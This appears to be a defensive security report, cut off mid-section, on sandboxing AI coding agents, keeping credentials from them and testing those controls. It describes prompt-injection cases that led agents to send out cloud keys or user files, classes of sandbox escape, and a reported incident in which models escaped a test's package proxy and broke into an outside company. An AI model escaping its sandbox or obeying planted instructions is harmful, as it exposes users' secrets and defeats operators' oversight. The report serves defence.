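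People seem more willing to exercise judgment over whole plans than over single actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections surely concern the plan's quality rather than its safety, but they show that people read plans. A platform could ask the developer to approve the task's scope at the start, then interrupt only for actions that fall outside it or are hard to undo. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. For the final upload, the approval prompt should show the destination and the exact changes, and clearly mark the new signing key as coming from text in the repository.

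## Confining the code that the agent runs

Allowing an agent to run the test suite also allows the repository's code to run, and that code can read files, open network connections and start other programs without making a tool call. A permission check such as CapScope's finishes before pytest loads the first test file.

A sandbox limits what a process can do while it runs. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's harness checks a command's text before the command runs, while the operating system enforces the sandbox on the running process, "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests". The limit is the same whether the code came from the model, a contributor or a package maintainer.

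### What a sandbox has to control

A sandbox needs rules for which files a process can read, which it can change, and which network addresses it can reach. It also has to restrict system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel (the core of the operating system) to open a file, start a process or do anything else outside its own memory. A test suite needs only some of these calls, and some of the others could weaken the sandbox or expose kernel flaws to attack.

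All of these limits have to extend to child processes, because a test runner starts compilers, scripts and other tools. Even then, the limits can miss some processes that the agent causes to start. Pirch and colleagues found that when an agent starts a Docker container, a background service creates the new process, so it isn't a descendant of the agent. A sandboxed program can escape its limits by sending requests to a program outside the sandbox that acts for it, so Claude Code's macOS sandbox blocks by default the messages that applications use to control one another.

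File and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the 2025 announcement of the sandbox, points out that without network limits, code that can read the developer's SSH keys can send them away. Without file limits, the code can alter a file that later runs outside the sandbox, such as a shell startup script, and regain network access.

Claude Code's default sandbox settings restrict writing more than reading. Once the developer turns the sandbox on, commands can write only to the project, a temporary folder and any folders the developer has added, but they can read nearly the whole computer, including the cloud keys. Only the network limit keeps those keys on the machine. The list of permitted hosts starts empty, and each host the developer approves weakens the limit. A separate setting blocks access to the home folder and other places that hold personal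 files.

### Four kinds of boundary

The main options differ in which component has to withstand hostile code.

| Option | What has to work | What it protects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions | The host's kernel and the rules | Files and hosts that the rules exclude | Rules that need tuning for each tool |
| Container | The host's kernel and the container software | Files, processes and networks outside the container | Images to build and update |
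| WebAssembly | The WebAssembly runtime and every function it offers to the program | Everything those functions don't expose | Few existing development tools run in it |
| Small virtual machine (microVM) | The virtual machine monitor and the processor's virtualization features | The host's kernel and any files nobody shared | Slower startup, and more work to share files and ports |

**Operating-system restrictions** are the easiest to add to a laptop. Claude Code uses Seatbelt, which is built into macOS, and bubblewrap on Linux. Its sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. The agent's file tools follow permission rules instead, and hooks and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* therefore describes this sandbox as insufficient for fully unattended work and recommends putting the whole Claude Code process inside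 a boundary. A separate package, still a research preview, confines the whole process with the same operating-system features.

Containers give a program its own view of the file system, processes and network, but all containers on a machine share one kernel. *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that a kernel bug affecting one container therefore affects all of them. Google's gVisor reduces this risk by handling a container's system calls in a separate program, but this makes some software slower or incompatible.

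WebAssembly is a program format that lets code reach outside its own memory only through functions the host supplies. It suits small tools written for the purpose. IronClaw, a security-focused agent modelled on OpenClaw, runs tools this way and gives them access only to its workspace and a list of permitted web addresses. It doesn't confine tools from MCP servers this way. The developer's test suite would be a poor fit for WebAssembly, since it needs a normal Python installation and probably starts other programs.

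A microVM runs its own stripped-down kernel on virtual hardware. Hostile code would have to break out of the virtual machine monitor, the program that runs the virtual machine, to reach the host. Cloud companies use this method to run strangers' code, and Anthropic says a dedicated virtual machine provides the strongest separation of the options it compares. Prasakis agrees that microVMs isolate better than containers, but says they are harder to compare with Seatbelt because the result depends on the threat model and the quality of each implementation.

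### Sandlock: fast restrictions without a virtual machine

An agent can run dozens of short commands a minute, so a sandbox that takes a noticeable fraction of a second to start can become annoying. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox for Linux that needs no administrator rights and starts in a few milliseconds.

Sandlock divides its rules by when they can be decided. Some are known before the program starts, such as which folders it may read. Sandlock gives these to the kernel, using a Linux feature called Landlock and a filter on system calls. Other decisions depend on what the program does. When it tries to connect to a particular host, for example, the kernel pauses the call and notifies a supervisor outside the sandbox:

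1. The supervisor copies the destination address from the program's memory.
2. It checks the copy against the list of permitted destinations.
3. If the address is permitted, the supervisor makes the connection itself, using the copy.

Otherwise, the program could pass the supervisor a permitted address and then replace it before the kernel made the connection. If Sandlock can't safely decide whether to allow a call, it denies it.

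A host application can also tighten the rules during a run. Installing packages requires network access, but running the tests may not, so the application can withdraw that access when the test runner starts. Wang and Zheng warn that a program's name is only a hint about what is happening, because hostile code can rename itself. After the change, the kernel and the supervisor enforce the tighter limits whatever the program is called.

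In their measurements on one workstation, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the startup of a simple command, and Docker took 44 times as long as Sandlock overall. The database program Redis ran at its normal speed in Sandlock and at about 76% of it in Docker. Network messages that the supervisor must check took about 35 microseconds longer, which is negligible next to a model call lasting seconds. The test runner pytest worked without modification.

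Wang and Zheng also give approximate startup times for other systems: 30 milliseconds for bubblewrap, 100 for the microVM system Firecracker, 200 for gVisor and 300 for Docker without administrator rights. *Tracekit Box* puts Firecracker in the low hundreds of milliseconds. These differences matter mostly if every command gets a new environment. Starting a new Docker container for each of a hundred commands would take about 30 seconds in total. Using one container for the whole task avoids most of that delay, but anything one command leaves behind can affect the next.

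All ten of Sandlock's protection tests gave the expected result. They covered actions such as reading a forbidden file or contacting an unlisted host, so they show that the rules work as written but don't rule out a breakout by a determined attacker. Sandlock's protection also depends on the host's kernel being secure, and Wang and Zheng still recommend a microVM when hostile users share a machine.

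### SideKernel: a microVM that people might use

Prasakis designed SideKernel around the complaints of people who had tried sandboxes. Of the 33 current and former sandbox users in his survey, 8 had trouble with networking, 8 disliked setting up their tools again, and 7 found it hard or slow to share files. SideKernel starts a new Linux microVM for each session and shares the current project folder with it. It copies in the user's Claude skills and plugins, and makes any port that opens inside the microVM available on the host. A proxy on the host adds Claude's credentials to requests, so the credentials stay out of the microVM.

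Some of these conveniences carry risks. The agent can change or destroy anything in the shared folder, and the automatic ports let a malicious program offer a service on the developer's own machine. If a user saves an installed setup for later sessions, any harmful package in it is saved too. The network control is also too coarse to allow individual hosts. When switched on, it blocks everything except Anthropic's model service, so downloading a single missing package requires opening access to the whole internet.

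SideKernel passed 19 of 23 tests for particular features, the same number as Docker Sandboxes, Docker's microVM product. Prasakis wrote and scored the tests himself. The tests didn't measure resistance to attack, and nobody has formally reviewed SideKernel's security. They also didn't measure speed, so SideKernel and Sandlock can't be compared on overhead, though each addresses a real reason people leave sandboxes off.

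### What 84% fewer prompts measures

Anthropic reported in 2025 that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. The reduction is plausible because Claude Code can run a command without asking for permission when the sandbox already limits what the command can do.

The figure measures interruptions, not how many attacks the sandbox stopped or how many harmful commands ran inside it without a prompt. A badly configured sandbox with access to every file and host could eliminate as many prompts. Fewer prompts may still help people notice the dangerous ones, but Anthropic's announcement includes no measurement of that effect.

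### Restricting the network

Most network limits for agents are lists of permitted hosts. Claude Code gives sandboxed commands no direct route to the network and sends their traffic through a proxy on the developer's machine. The proxy checks each host's name, then refuses names that resolve only to the machine itself or to certain other local addresses, including the one that serves temporary credentials on cloud machines. Many database clients don't use the proxy, so they can't connect.

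By default, the proxy doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so it can check that a command is contacting a permitted host, but not what the command sends there or which account receives it. This is a problem with any service where anyone can create an account. If the developer permits a code-hosting site so that the agent can download a library, a malicious test may be able to upload the company's source code to a stranger's project on the same site.

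Sandlock can limit requests by method and path, for instance by allowing downloads from one address but no uploads. To apply these limits to encrypted traffic, the sandboxed programs have to accept a certificate that lets Sandlock's proxy read their requests, which adds another component with access to all of that traffic. Allowing fewer destinations is simpler. Tests that need no outside service can run without a network, and a private mirror of approved packages can replace the public registries.

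The mirror then needs as much protection as the sandbox, because it connects the sandbox to the outside network. According to OpenAI (2026), models in an internal hacking test in July 2026 were permitted network access only through a package proxy. OpenAI reports that they exploited an unknown flaw in the proxy to reach the internet and break into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company.

### Four agents under the same attacks

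In May 2026, Pirch and colleagues, from TU Berlin and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, compared the protections of four agents. Besides OpenClaw and IronClaw, they tested Nanobot, which has a deliberately small core, and NemoClaw, Nvidia's wrapper that runs OpenClaw in a restricted container.

The researchers installed each agent in its own virtual machine and restored a clean snapshot before every test. A monitor in the kernel recorded what the agent and its child processes did, so the result didn't depend on the agent's own report. The attacker could either send the agent chat messages or supply a skill. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. All four agents used Qwen3.5-122B and mostly default settings, but the researchers turned on Nanobot's optional sandbox, as its documentation recommends.

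| Protection under attack | Attacks | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over which commands and downloads run | 2 | 2 | 0 (1 not applicable) | 2 | 2 |
| Separation of users, skills and memory | 5 | 5 | 3 (2 not applicable) | 3 | 5 |
| Sandbox around files, settings and secrets | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Limits on web requests and messages | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
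| Protection of logs and audits | 2 | 2 | 1 (1 not applicable) | 0 (1 not applicable) | 2 |
| Successful attacks | 16 | 16 | 7 | 7 | 11 |

The sandboxes protected files, settings and secrets fairly well. Only 2 of the 15 attacks on these targets succeeded against the three agents that used a sandbox. One changed IronClaw's configuration, and the other extracted NemoClaw's system prompt. All five such attacks succeeded against OpenClaw, whose sandbox is off by default.

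Confining the whole agent does little to protect its users and skills from one another. In all four agents, one user could obtain another's data. For OpenClaw, this confirms a limit that its maintainers state openly. All four could also be made to message outsiders. NemoClaw blocked arbitrary web requests but not these messages, which went through a chat service it was meant to use.

IronClaw was designed for security, but its total is low partly because it lacks some features, which made four attacks inapplicable. Turning on an ordinary sandbox brought Nanobot, a small, general-purpose agent, to the same total with only one attack inapplicable.

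OpenClaw's result depended heavily on the model. When Pirch and colleagues repeated the attacks with GPT-5.5, only 5 of the 16 worked against OpenClaw, though 6 of the original 7 still worked against IronClaw. To save money, they didn't adapt the attacks on OpenClaw to the new model, and a persistent attacker would probably do better. The original result shows that OpenClaw's default installation had little to stop a model that followed an attacker's instructions, though some models may not follow them. The tests used OpenClaw's release 2026.4.15 and other versions from that spring. They reported the weaknesses to all four projects.

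They recommend several techniques that operating systems have used for decades:

- Run every tool that can start a program inside a sandbox, with no route to an unrestricted shell.
- Apply the same outbound limits to web requests, shell commands, email and chat messages, because an attacker will use whichever route has no filter.
- Give each user a separate session store and workspace, and each tool only the data it needs.
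- Keep a fixed register of tools that a skill can't replace or redirect.
- Write logs to storage where the agent can only add entries.

The first two need little new research, and the four projects already have parts of them. Separating tools is harder for an agent than for an operating system, because agents often let the model combine the output of one tool with the next. Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each tool a fresh context with defined inputs and outputs, which would somewhat limit how freely the model can combine them.

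### How sandboxes fail

Published flaws in agent sandboxes fall into a few classes, and a reviewer can look for each of them:

- Code inside the sandbox may be able to create or change settings that the harness later obeys, so the harness has to protect those locations even when no file exists there yet, as Claude Code has done since it fixed a flaw listed by GitLab.
- A trusted program outside may act on a file or link that sandboxed code created, so it has to treat everything from the sandbox as untrusted and check where links lead, which was the lesson of another Claude Code flaw that GitLab lists as fixed.
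- A network filter may approve a destination that passes data on to somewhere else, as Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reported of Vercel Sandbox, for which the company had no patch by 13 October, so secrets should stay out of the sandbox even when the list of hosts is short.
- The kernel, container software or virtual machine monitor may itself have a flaw, so operators need to install updates quickly and put a second boundary around anything valuable.

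A sandbox also gives no protection if it silently fails to start. If Claude Code can't start its sandbox, for example because a Linux package is missing, it runs commands without one by default. A setting prevents Claude Code from starting in that case.

The retry feature is easier to overlook. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the model can ask to run it again outside. In manual mode the user normally sees a prompt, but a permission rule that matches the command also approves the retry, without a prompt. If a standing rule allows the test command, a test that fails because the sandbox blocked it could run again with full access to the cloud keys. Turning the retry off is safer for anyone who relies on this sandbox to run strangers' code.

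### Environments to throw away

A disposable environment is deleted after one task, along with any hidden program or altered setting left inside it. SideKernel and *Tracekit Box* use a new virtual machine for each task. Sandlock can provide part of the benefit without a virtual machine by redirecting a program's file changes to a separate layer, which the user can inspect and then keep or discard.

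Loading packages and data may account for more of the delay than starting the machine. *Readie* (2026) attributes long sandbox startup times to this loading, and prepares snapshots with common packages and data already in memory. In a test with 15,000 scripts, this shortened both the startup and the total time. For a single project, a team could build an image with the dependencies installed and start every task from it. The team would have to rebuild the image whenever the dependencies changed, and keep agents from writing to it.

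Deleting the environment can't recall data already sent to a stranger or a message already sent to a customer. The agent's useful work also has to leave the environment. *Tracekit Box* requires a separate decision before returning each changed file, so a job that should have edited one source file can't also return a new build script unnoticed.

### A sandbox for the failing tests

For the failing-tests task, it makes sense to run the whole agent in a disposable microVM and the test command in a tighter sandbox inside that microVM.

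1. The harness starts the microVM from an image that contains the project's dependencies and copies the repository into it. The developer's home folder, cloud keys and hosting token stay outside.
2. The agent can reach only the model provider, through a proxy on the host that adds the credential. If the repair needs a new package, the developer approves it and the machine gets it from a private mirror.
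3. Each test run starts in the inner sandbox. It can read the project and its dependencies, write to the project copy and a temporary folder, and use a limited amount of memory and time. It has no network.
4. If either boundary fails to start, the task stops.
5. The agent's changes leave as a list of edits, which the harness applies to a clean copy of the repository. Changes to hooks, agent settings, editor settings or build-server files need their own approval.
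6. The harness deletes the microVM.

The inner sandbox keeps the tests from using the agent's connection to the provider. The clean copy in step five matters because git can run programs named in a project's own settings. If the tests need a database, it has to run inside the microVM, and the inner sandbox needs a route to that one service.

This arrangement supports the threat model's claim that a contributor who controls the whole repository can't get the cloud keys off the machine. To do that, an attacker would need to exploit a flaw in the virtual machine monitor, the proxy or the code that receives the edits.

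A developer who doesn't want to run a virtual machine can get much of this from Claude Code's own sandbox by changing several defaults. The developer has to turn the sandbox on, block reads outside the project, have unlisted hosts refused without a prompt, disable retries, and make Claude Code refuse to start if the sandbox is unavailable. The developer should disable retries in a managed settings file or with a launch option, because Claude Code then also ignores repository settings that would loosen the sandbox. An ordinary user setting only disables the retries. Hooks and MCP servers still run outside the sandbox, so the developer should leave the project's own hooks and servers disabled.

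Even the stronger version doesn't stop the false signing key or tests that wrongly report success. The company's private code still goes to the model provider, because the agent can't work on it otherwise. And once the developer accepts the changes, they run wherever the project normally runs. A harmful line that could do nothing in the microVM could read the cloud keys the next time someone starts the program on their own laptop, or use the deployment credentials on the build server.

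## Keeping credentials out of the agent's reach

Even inside a microVM, an agent needs a way to prove it is authorized to download a private package or upload its own fix. The easiest way is to leave a token where the agent's programs can find it.

### How credentials come within reach

Most of these tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them, so every place that holds a copy needs protection.

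**Files** are the most obvious place for an agent to find credentials. OpenClaw's *Secrets management* warns that an agent can read any plain-text credential in a file it can open, including OpenClaw's own settings. Operators can replace these credentials with references to a separate secret store, but this is optional, and OpenClaw describes the references as "not a process-isolation boundary". If an old backup of the settings still contains a credential, the agent can print it with a shell command.

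Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt included an instruction to send the contents of a cloud credentials file to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic points out that its model-level defenses had nothing unusual to detect, because the request came from the user. A sender check would have passed it for the same reason. Blocking access to the file or to the outside address would have prevented the leak.

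A token stored in an environment variable for one upload tool can also reach the test runner and every package the tests load. According to Jiangren's *Claude Code Sandboxing*, commands in Claude Code's sandbox inherit the full environment by default, including tokens. According to the blog Arrange Act Assert, Claude Code has had a setting since version 2.1.187 that can block credential files the user lists and remove sensitive variables before each sandboxed command runs.

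**Logs and web addresses** can contain secrets by accident. Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw had written Telegram bot tokens to its debug logs. Its macOS app also put the gateway's token and password in the web address it used to open the dashboard. The dashboard then saved the token in the browser's storage. Miggo's *GHSA-rchv-x836-w7xp* lists release 2026.3.7 as the fix.

**The model's context** can hold secrets too. An NVIDIA tutorial on using Claude Code in a sandbox has the user paste a GitHub token into the conversation. The harness then sends the token to the model provider with each later request, and an attacker can plant text designed to make the model repeat it. Deleting the sandbox doesn't delete the provider's copy. A developer who has pasted a token into a chat should replace it after finishing the task.

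### Sending a valid token to the wrong address

A program can store a token safely and still leak it by connecting to the wrong server. OpenClaw's browser dashboard had this flaw (CVE-2026-25253). It accepted a gateway address from the link that opened it, connected immediately and sent the stored token. To steal the token, an attacker only had to get an operator to click a link containing the address of the attacker's server.

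According to OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), the attacker could then use the token to change the gateway's sandbox and tool settings and run code on its machine. Restricting the gateway to local connections didn't help, because the operator's own browser made the outgoing connection. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10 and lists release 2026.1.29 as the fix. The dashboard now asks the user to confirm a new gateway address before connecting. Blocking new addresses entirely would have been awkward for operators who use several gateways, but a user who is fooled by a malicious link may also confirm the attacker's address.

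GitLab's *CVE-2026-26322* (2026) describes a similar flaw in OpenClaw's tools. A tool call could supply the gateway address, so a manipulated model could choose where OpenClaw connected. OSV's *GHSA-g6q9-8fvw-f7rf* (2026) describes only unwanted connections, for example to machines on a private network. But Suwansathit and colleagues, who examined the code, say that the gateway client sends its token while connecting, so even an attempted connection could reveal it. If they are right, the flaw is considerably more serious than the OSV advisory suggests.

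Release 2026.2.14 fixed it by checking the address against an allowlist before connecting. The list contains only the local gateway on its configured port and any remote gateway the operator has set. This check is stronger than a confirmation prompt, and it blocks little legitimate use because an agent rarely has a good reason to choose a new gateway.

GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026) describes the same mistake in another feature. Until release 2026.5.2, OpenClaw could send gateway credentials to a local address chosen by the model, where a program other than the gateway could be listening. Claude Code also failed to verify the destination in CVE-2026-21852, which let a repository redirect requests carrying the user's API key.

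To prevent such flaws more generally, a platform can store each credential with the address it belongs to and let only one piece of code send it. That code would not send the credential to any other address, even if a developer forgot to add a check to a new feature.

### How a credential broker works

A credential broker is a service outside the sandbox that holds credentials and uses them on the agent's behalf. Anthropic built one for Managed Agents, its service for running agents in the cloud. In the original design, generated code ran in the same container as the credentials, so planted text "only had to convince Claude to read its own environment" to expose them, according to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*. An attacker who obtained the credentials could also start new sessions without the original session's restrictions.

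In the current design, a call to an outside service works like this:

1. Before the session, the operator stores the credential in a vault. The service never returns the secret once the operator has saved it.
2. The agent calls a tool on an MCP server. The call goes to a proxy outside the sandbox, with a token that identifies the session.
3. The proxy checks which vault belongs to that session and retrieves the credential for that server.
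4. The proxy adds the credential and makes the call.
5. The result goes back to the agent.

The model, the generated code and the harness never receive the credential.

Many command-line programs don't use MCP and instead read a secret from an environment variable. For these, Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes a placeholder, a meaningless string that takes the secret's place in the sandbox. When a request leaves the sandbox for a host on the operator's list, the service replaces the placeholder with the real secret. The operator can limit the replacement to the request's headers, where keys usually go. This is safer because the agent often builds the body of a request from text it is working with. By default, however, the service replaces placeholders in both the headers and the body.

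Placeholders don't work for every program. Some programs check the format of a key when they start and may reject the placeholder. Others, including Amazon's cloud tools, use the secret to compute a signature, which will be wrong if they use a placeholder instead. If a service exchanges the secret for a new token, that token arrives in the sandbox unprotected. Anthropic therefore tells operators to make such exchanges themselves and store the resulting token in the vault.

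Docker's *Credentials* describes a similar proxy for Docker's sandboxes, and *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* (Schmid, 2026) describes one for Google's Gemini agents. Such a proxy has to decrypt encrypted traffic before it can insert a secret. Anthropic's guide to secure deployment offers an alternative in which the agent calls a custom tool and a service outside the sandbox makes the authenticated request. This avoids intercepting encrypted traffic, but someone has to write a tool for each service.

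The security company Pluto Security tested Managed Agents from inside the sandbox in April 2026. It found no way to reach the vault's credentials, but the agent could see ordinary environment variables, mounted files and the system prompt. The vault doesn't protect a token that an operator puts in any of those places. Pluto Security also found that one API key gives access to every agent, session and log in a workspace, so that key needs protection too.

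### Theft and misuse

A broker prevents an attacker from copying a credential, but code in the sandbox can still use the credential through the broker. Ubl and Arora (2026) explain this limit in *Security boundaries in agentic architectures*, which compares four designs. They work for Vercel, which sells a sandbox with a secret-injecting proxy, so their account of what the proxy can't do is useful evidence.

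| Design | Can generated code copy the credentials? | Can it use them during the session? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, code and credentials share one environment | Yes | Yes |
| A proxy holds the credentials, but agent and code share an environment | Not those the proxy holds | Yes |
| Code runs in a separate sandbox without credentials | No | No |
| Code runs in a separate sandbox, and a proxy adds credentials | No | Yes |

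Ubl and Arora recommend the last design for production systems. It is the safest design for code that has to call outside services, but the third design is safer for code that doesn't. The failing tests, for example, don't need to contact the code-hosting service, so the broker shouldn't accept requests from them.

Some products mix these designs. VentureBeat reported in April 2026 that Nvidia's NemoClaw kept the model provider's keys outside the sandbox but passed tokens for Telegram, Slack and Discord into it as environment variables. Code in the sandbox could therefore copy the chat tokens but not the provider's keys.

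Theft is usually worse than misuse because a thief can use the token from another machine long after the session ends, and the platform may record nothing. Misuse has to pass through the broker, which can log, block or interrupt it. Misuse can still do permanent harm, such as deleting a repository.

A broker also has to control whose credentials leave the sandbox. Anthropic describes an attack on Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, in which a malicious file contained hidden instructions and the attacker's own API key. Claude used that key to upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The attack stole none of the user's credentials, and the network filter allowed the traffic because Cowork needs to reach Anthropic's servers. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that accepts only the session's own token. Vercel's and Docker's proxies provide a similar safeguard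 by overwriting any login header that the sandboxed code supplies.

### Limiting what a session can misuse

**Narrow scopes** limit which resources a credential can reach and what actions it allows there. Anthropic considers them insufficient alone because they rest on an assumption about what a model can't do with a limited token, and models keep improving. That is a good reason to keep even narrow tokens out of the sandbox. A platform still needs narrow scopes when a broker keeps the tokens out, because the scope determines how much damage misuse can do.

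Ubl and Arora recommend giving a support agent a tool that can look up only the current customer. If the tool accepted any customer number, planted text could lead the agent to enter another customer's number.

**Short lifetimes** limit how long a leaked token works. Red Hat's *Zero Trust for autonomous agentic AI systems* (2026) describes issuing a new token for each step of a task. The agent platform presents the user's token to an identity provider, the service that issues tokens, and requests a new one for a particular tool. The new token has fewer permissions, expires sooner and works only for that tool. It also records the user and the program acting for them, so an investigator can tell the agent's actions from the user's.

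Replacing a token helps only if services stop accepting the old one. OpenClaw's gateway used to read its token settings only at startup, so it might keep accepting the old token after an operator replaced it, until someone restarted the gateway, according to GitLab's *GHSA-xmxx-7p24-h892* (2026). Managed Agents periodically checks the vault again during a session, so replacing or deleting a credential takes effect without a restart, though there may be a short delay.

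**Separate identities for reading and writing** make write permission, the more dangerous of the two, unavailable for most of the work. According to *Managed Agents*, a reference file for Anthropic's service, read permission is enough to clone a repository, but pushing changes requires write permission. The broker can therefore use a read-only identity while the agent investigates the tests and switch to the writing identity for the upload, provided that the harness or the developer, not the model, decides when to switch.

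**Per-request rules** can set limits that a token can't. In the cloud version of Claude Code, git logs in to a proxy with a limited credential. As Anthropic describes it, the proxy checks that credential and the contents of the request, for instance to confirm that the agent is pushing only to the configured branch. It then attaches the real token and forwards the request to GitHub. The refund limit in the customer-support example would work the same way.

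### The failing tests with two different tokens

Suppose the developer wants the agent to upload its fix to GitHub. The developer may already have a classic personal access token, GitHub's older kind. Such a token can access every repository its owner can, and may never expire (GitHub, 2022). Its "repo" permission covers all the data in the owner's private repositories.

A developer who follows the documentation could still end up with such a token. Anthropic's *Accessing GitHub* advises using the minimum permissions, but says that cloning a private repository requires "repo". GitHub's newer fine-grained tokens can do the same job with less access. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* explains that the owner can limit them to chosen repositories and specific permissions.

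Limiting a token to proposing changes takes more work. To propose a fix from a branch in the same repository, the agent has to push that branch, which requires write access to the repository's contents, and that access isn't limited to one branch. The broker must therefore accept pushes only to a new branch for this task, and the repository should require a person's review before any change reaches the main branch.

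The table covers the case where an attacker controls everything the agent does during the session. The broker in the middle column adds the token to any GitHub request.

| What a compromised session could do | Broad token beside the agent | Broad token behind a broker | One-repository token behind a broker with a branch rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read this project's code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read the developer's other private repositories | Yes | Yes | No |
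| Change other repositories the developer can write to | Yes | Yes | No |
| Change this project's main branch | Yes, unless the repository's rules forbid it | Yes, unless the repository's rules forbid it | No |
| Propose a harmful change to this project | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copy the token and use it after the session | Yes, until it expires or someone revokes it | No | No |

Putting the broad token behind a broker changes only the last row. The developer's other projects stay exposed until someone narrows the token or adds rules to the broker.

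The limits also have to cover every route to GitHub. Managed Agents can use GitHub's MCP server as well as git, and can create branches, commit changes and push them through that server. A branch rule that checks only git traffic would miss those pushes, so the credential for the MCP server needs equally narrow permissions, and pushes made with it need their own branch check.

Even with the narrowest token, the developer has to catch a false signing key in review. The team should also check whether its build server automatically builds new branches, because that could run the agent's code with the server's credentials before anyone has read it.

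For a task this small, the developer can avoid giving the agent any GitHub access. In the microVM setup, the harness already copies the repository in and takes the edits out, so it can also upload them with a token that the agent can't reach or use. The cloud keys don't belong in the broker.

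## Testing whether the controls hold

The setup for the failing tests depends on many assumptions, such as that the gateway recognizes the developer, the sandbox keeps the tests away from the cloud keys, and the broker accepts pushes to only one branch. The installed software may not behave as the platform's documentation describes. As with the threats in the threat model, a reviewer should turn each assumption into a claim that a test could refute, then run the test.

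| Claim | Test | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Only the developer can start a task | Send a harmless message from an unlisted account with the developer's display name, through every channel | The gateway refuses it before the model runs |
| The project starts nothing before the developer trusts it | Open a project whose settings name a harmless program | The program doesn't start |
| A changed skill can't load under an old review | Change one line of a reviewed skill | The harness refuses to load it |
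| Repository text can't add permissions | Request a write outside the project and an upload | The harness refuses both |
| The tests can't read the cloud keys | Put a dummy key in the usual place and have a test open it | The sandbox refuses |
| An approval covers one exact action | Approve a command, then change the script it runs | The harness asks again |
| A missing check stops the task | Turn off the sandbox and start the task | The task doesn't start |

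None of these tests needs a working attack. For the fourth, a script can replace the model and request the forbidden action directly. This is better than trying to mislead a real model, because a model's refusal can hide a missing control, as happened when Pirch and colleagues retested OpenClaw with GPT-5.5.

Each test that an action is refused also needs a matching test that a permitted action succeeds. A crashed gateway blocks the developer's messages as well as the stranger's, so testing only the stranger's message would not reveal the crash.

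### Defaults, combinations and updates

The reviewer should test a fresh installation before hardening it, since many users will never change the settings. The reviewer should also repeat the tests for each supported installation method. OpenClaw, for example, is more exposed in a container than in a regular installation. A few of its workspace channels also trust every member by default, and agents with its messaging tool can send messages across chat services unless the operator restricts them.

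Controls can fail in combination even when each works on its own. For example, testing Claude Code's permissions and sandbox separately would miss that a standing rule can approve a retry outside the sandbox. A reviewer can look for such cases by following one request from the chat message to its final effect and checking at each step that the identity, permission and resource are still the ones the previous step checked.

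An update can change what a setting does even when nobody has edited the setting. OpenClaw's default location for running commands has changed to "auto", so its audit now checks for operators who assume that commands run in the sandbox by default. The tests should therefore run again after any change in settings and after any update to the harness, the model or an extension.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends that both people and AI systems attack the controls before deployment. ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's official term for AI.) The guidance recommends using AI systems for this only where an action outside the test's scope couldn't harm critical systems.

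### What a configuration audit can find

OpenClaw has a built-in command that inspects an installation's settings and files. OpenClaw's *Running the security audit* says operators should run it after any configuration change and before exposing the gateway to a network.

Its most useful checks catch combinations that are easy to overlook. It warns if strangers can message an agent that has powerful tools, or if the operator has disabled the file-editing tools but left an unrestricted shell that can edit the same files. It also finds settings that have no effect, such as a sandbox that is configured but switched off, or a list of forbidden commands whose entries match only exact command names. According to OpenClaw's *Security CLI*, it also checks for unpinned plugins and for allowlists that rely on names that can change.

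The audit can repair some problems automatically. It closes open group chats to unlisted senders and tightens file permissions, but it doesn't replace credentials, disable tools or change which networks can reach the gateway. Those decisions depend on how the operator uses the installation.

A clean result means that the audit found none of the problems its developers had thought of. The audit couldn't warn about changeable names until somebody recognized that relying on them was a mistake. Before that, the Telegram adapter and its automated test contained the same wrong rule, so checking one against the other would have found nothing. To find a shared mistake like this, someone has to start from the chat service's own description of which identifiers are permanent.

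The audit also applies OpenClaw's threat model, so it treats unrestricted commands on the host as a deliberate default for trusted operators, not proof of a bug. The developer who runs strangers' tests has a different threat model and needs a stricter standard.

Operators can suppress findings they have accepted. The audit then removes them from the main list but always displays a notice that suppressions are active. An agent can change the suppressions with shell commands under the ordinary approval rules, which require no approval on a default installation. A misled agent could therefore hide a finding, so operators should keep earlier results where the agent can't alter them and compare each new result with the last.

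### Why a fixed benchmark is weak evidence

A fixed benchmark is a list of attacks written before the tested defense existed. If none of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds, we can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 0.3%. But that bound applies only to attempts drawn from the same source as the 1,000, which excludes new attacks written by someone who has studied the defense. This is why the defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested could do so well on fixed attacks and still fail against adaptive ones.

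Attackers can also try again, so a test that allows only one attempt per task can understate how often attacks succeed. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites results for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, in coding environments. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred.

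### An adaptive test of Progent

Narisetty and colleagues at the security company LaunchSafe argue that most evidence for defenses outside the model, such as CaMeL and FIDES, has the same weakness. In June 2026 they tested another such defense, Progent, against an attack designed for it.

Progent checks each tool call against rules about the tool and its arguments. Ordinary code enforces the rules, but a language model writes them and can change them during the task in response to what the tools return. The attack targeted that model. The attacker knew how Progent worked and controlled some of the text the agent read, but couldn't alter the models or the enforcement code.

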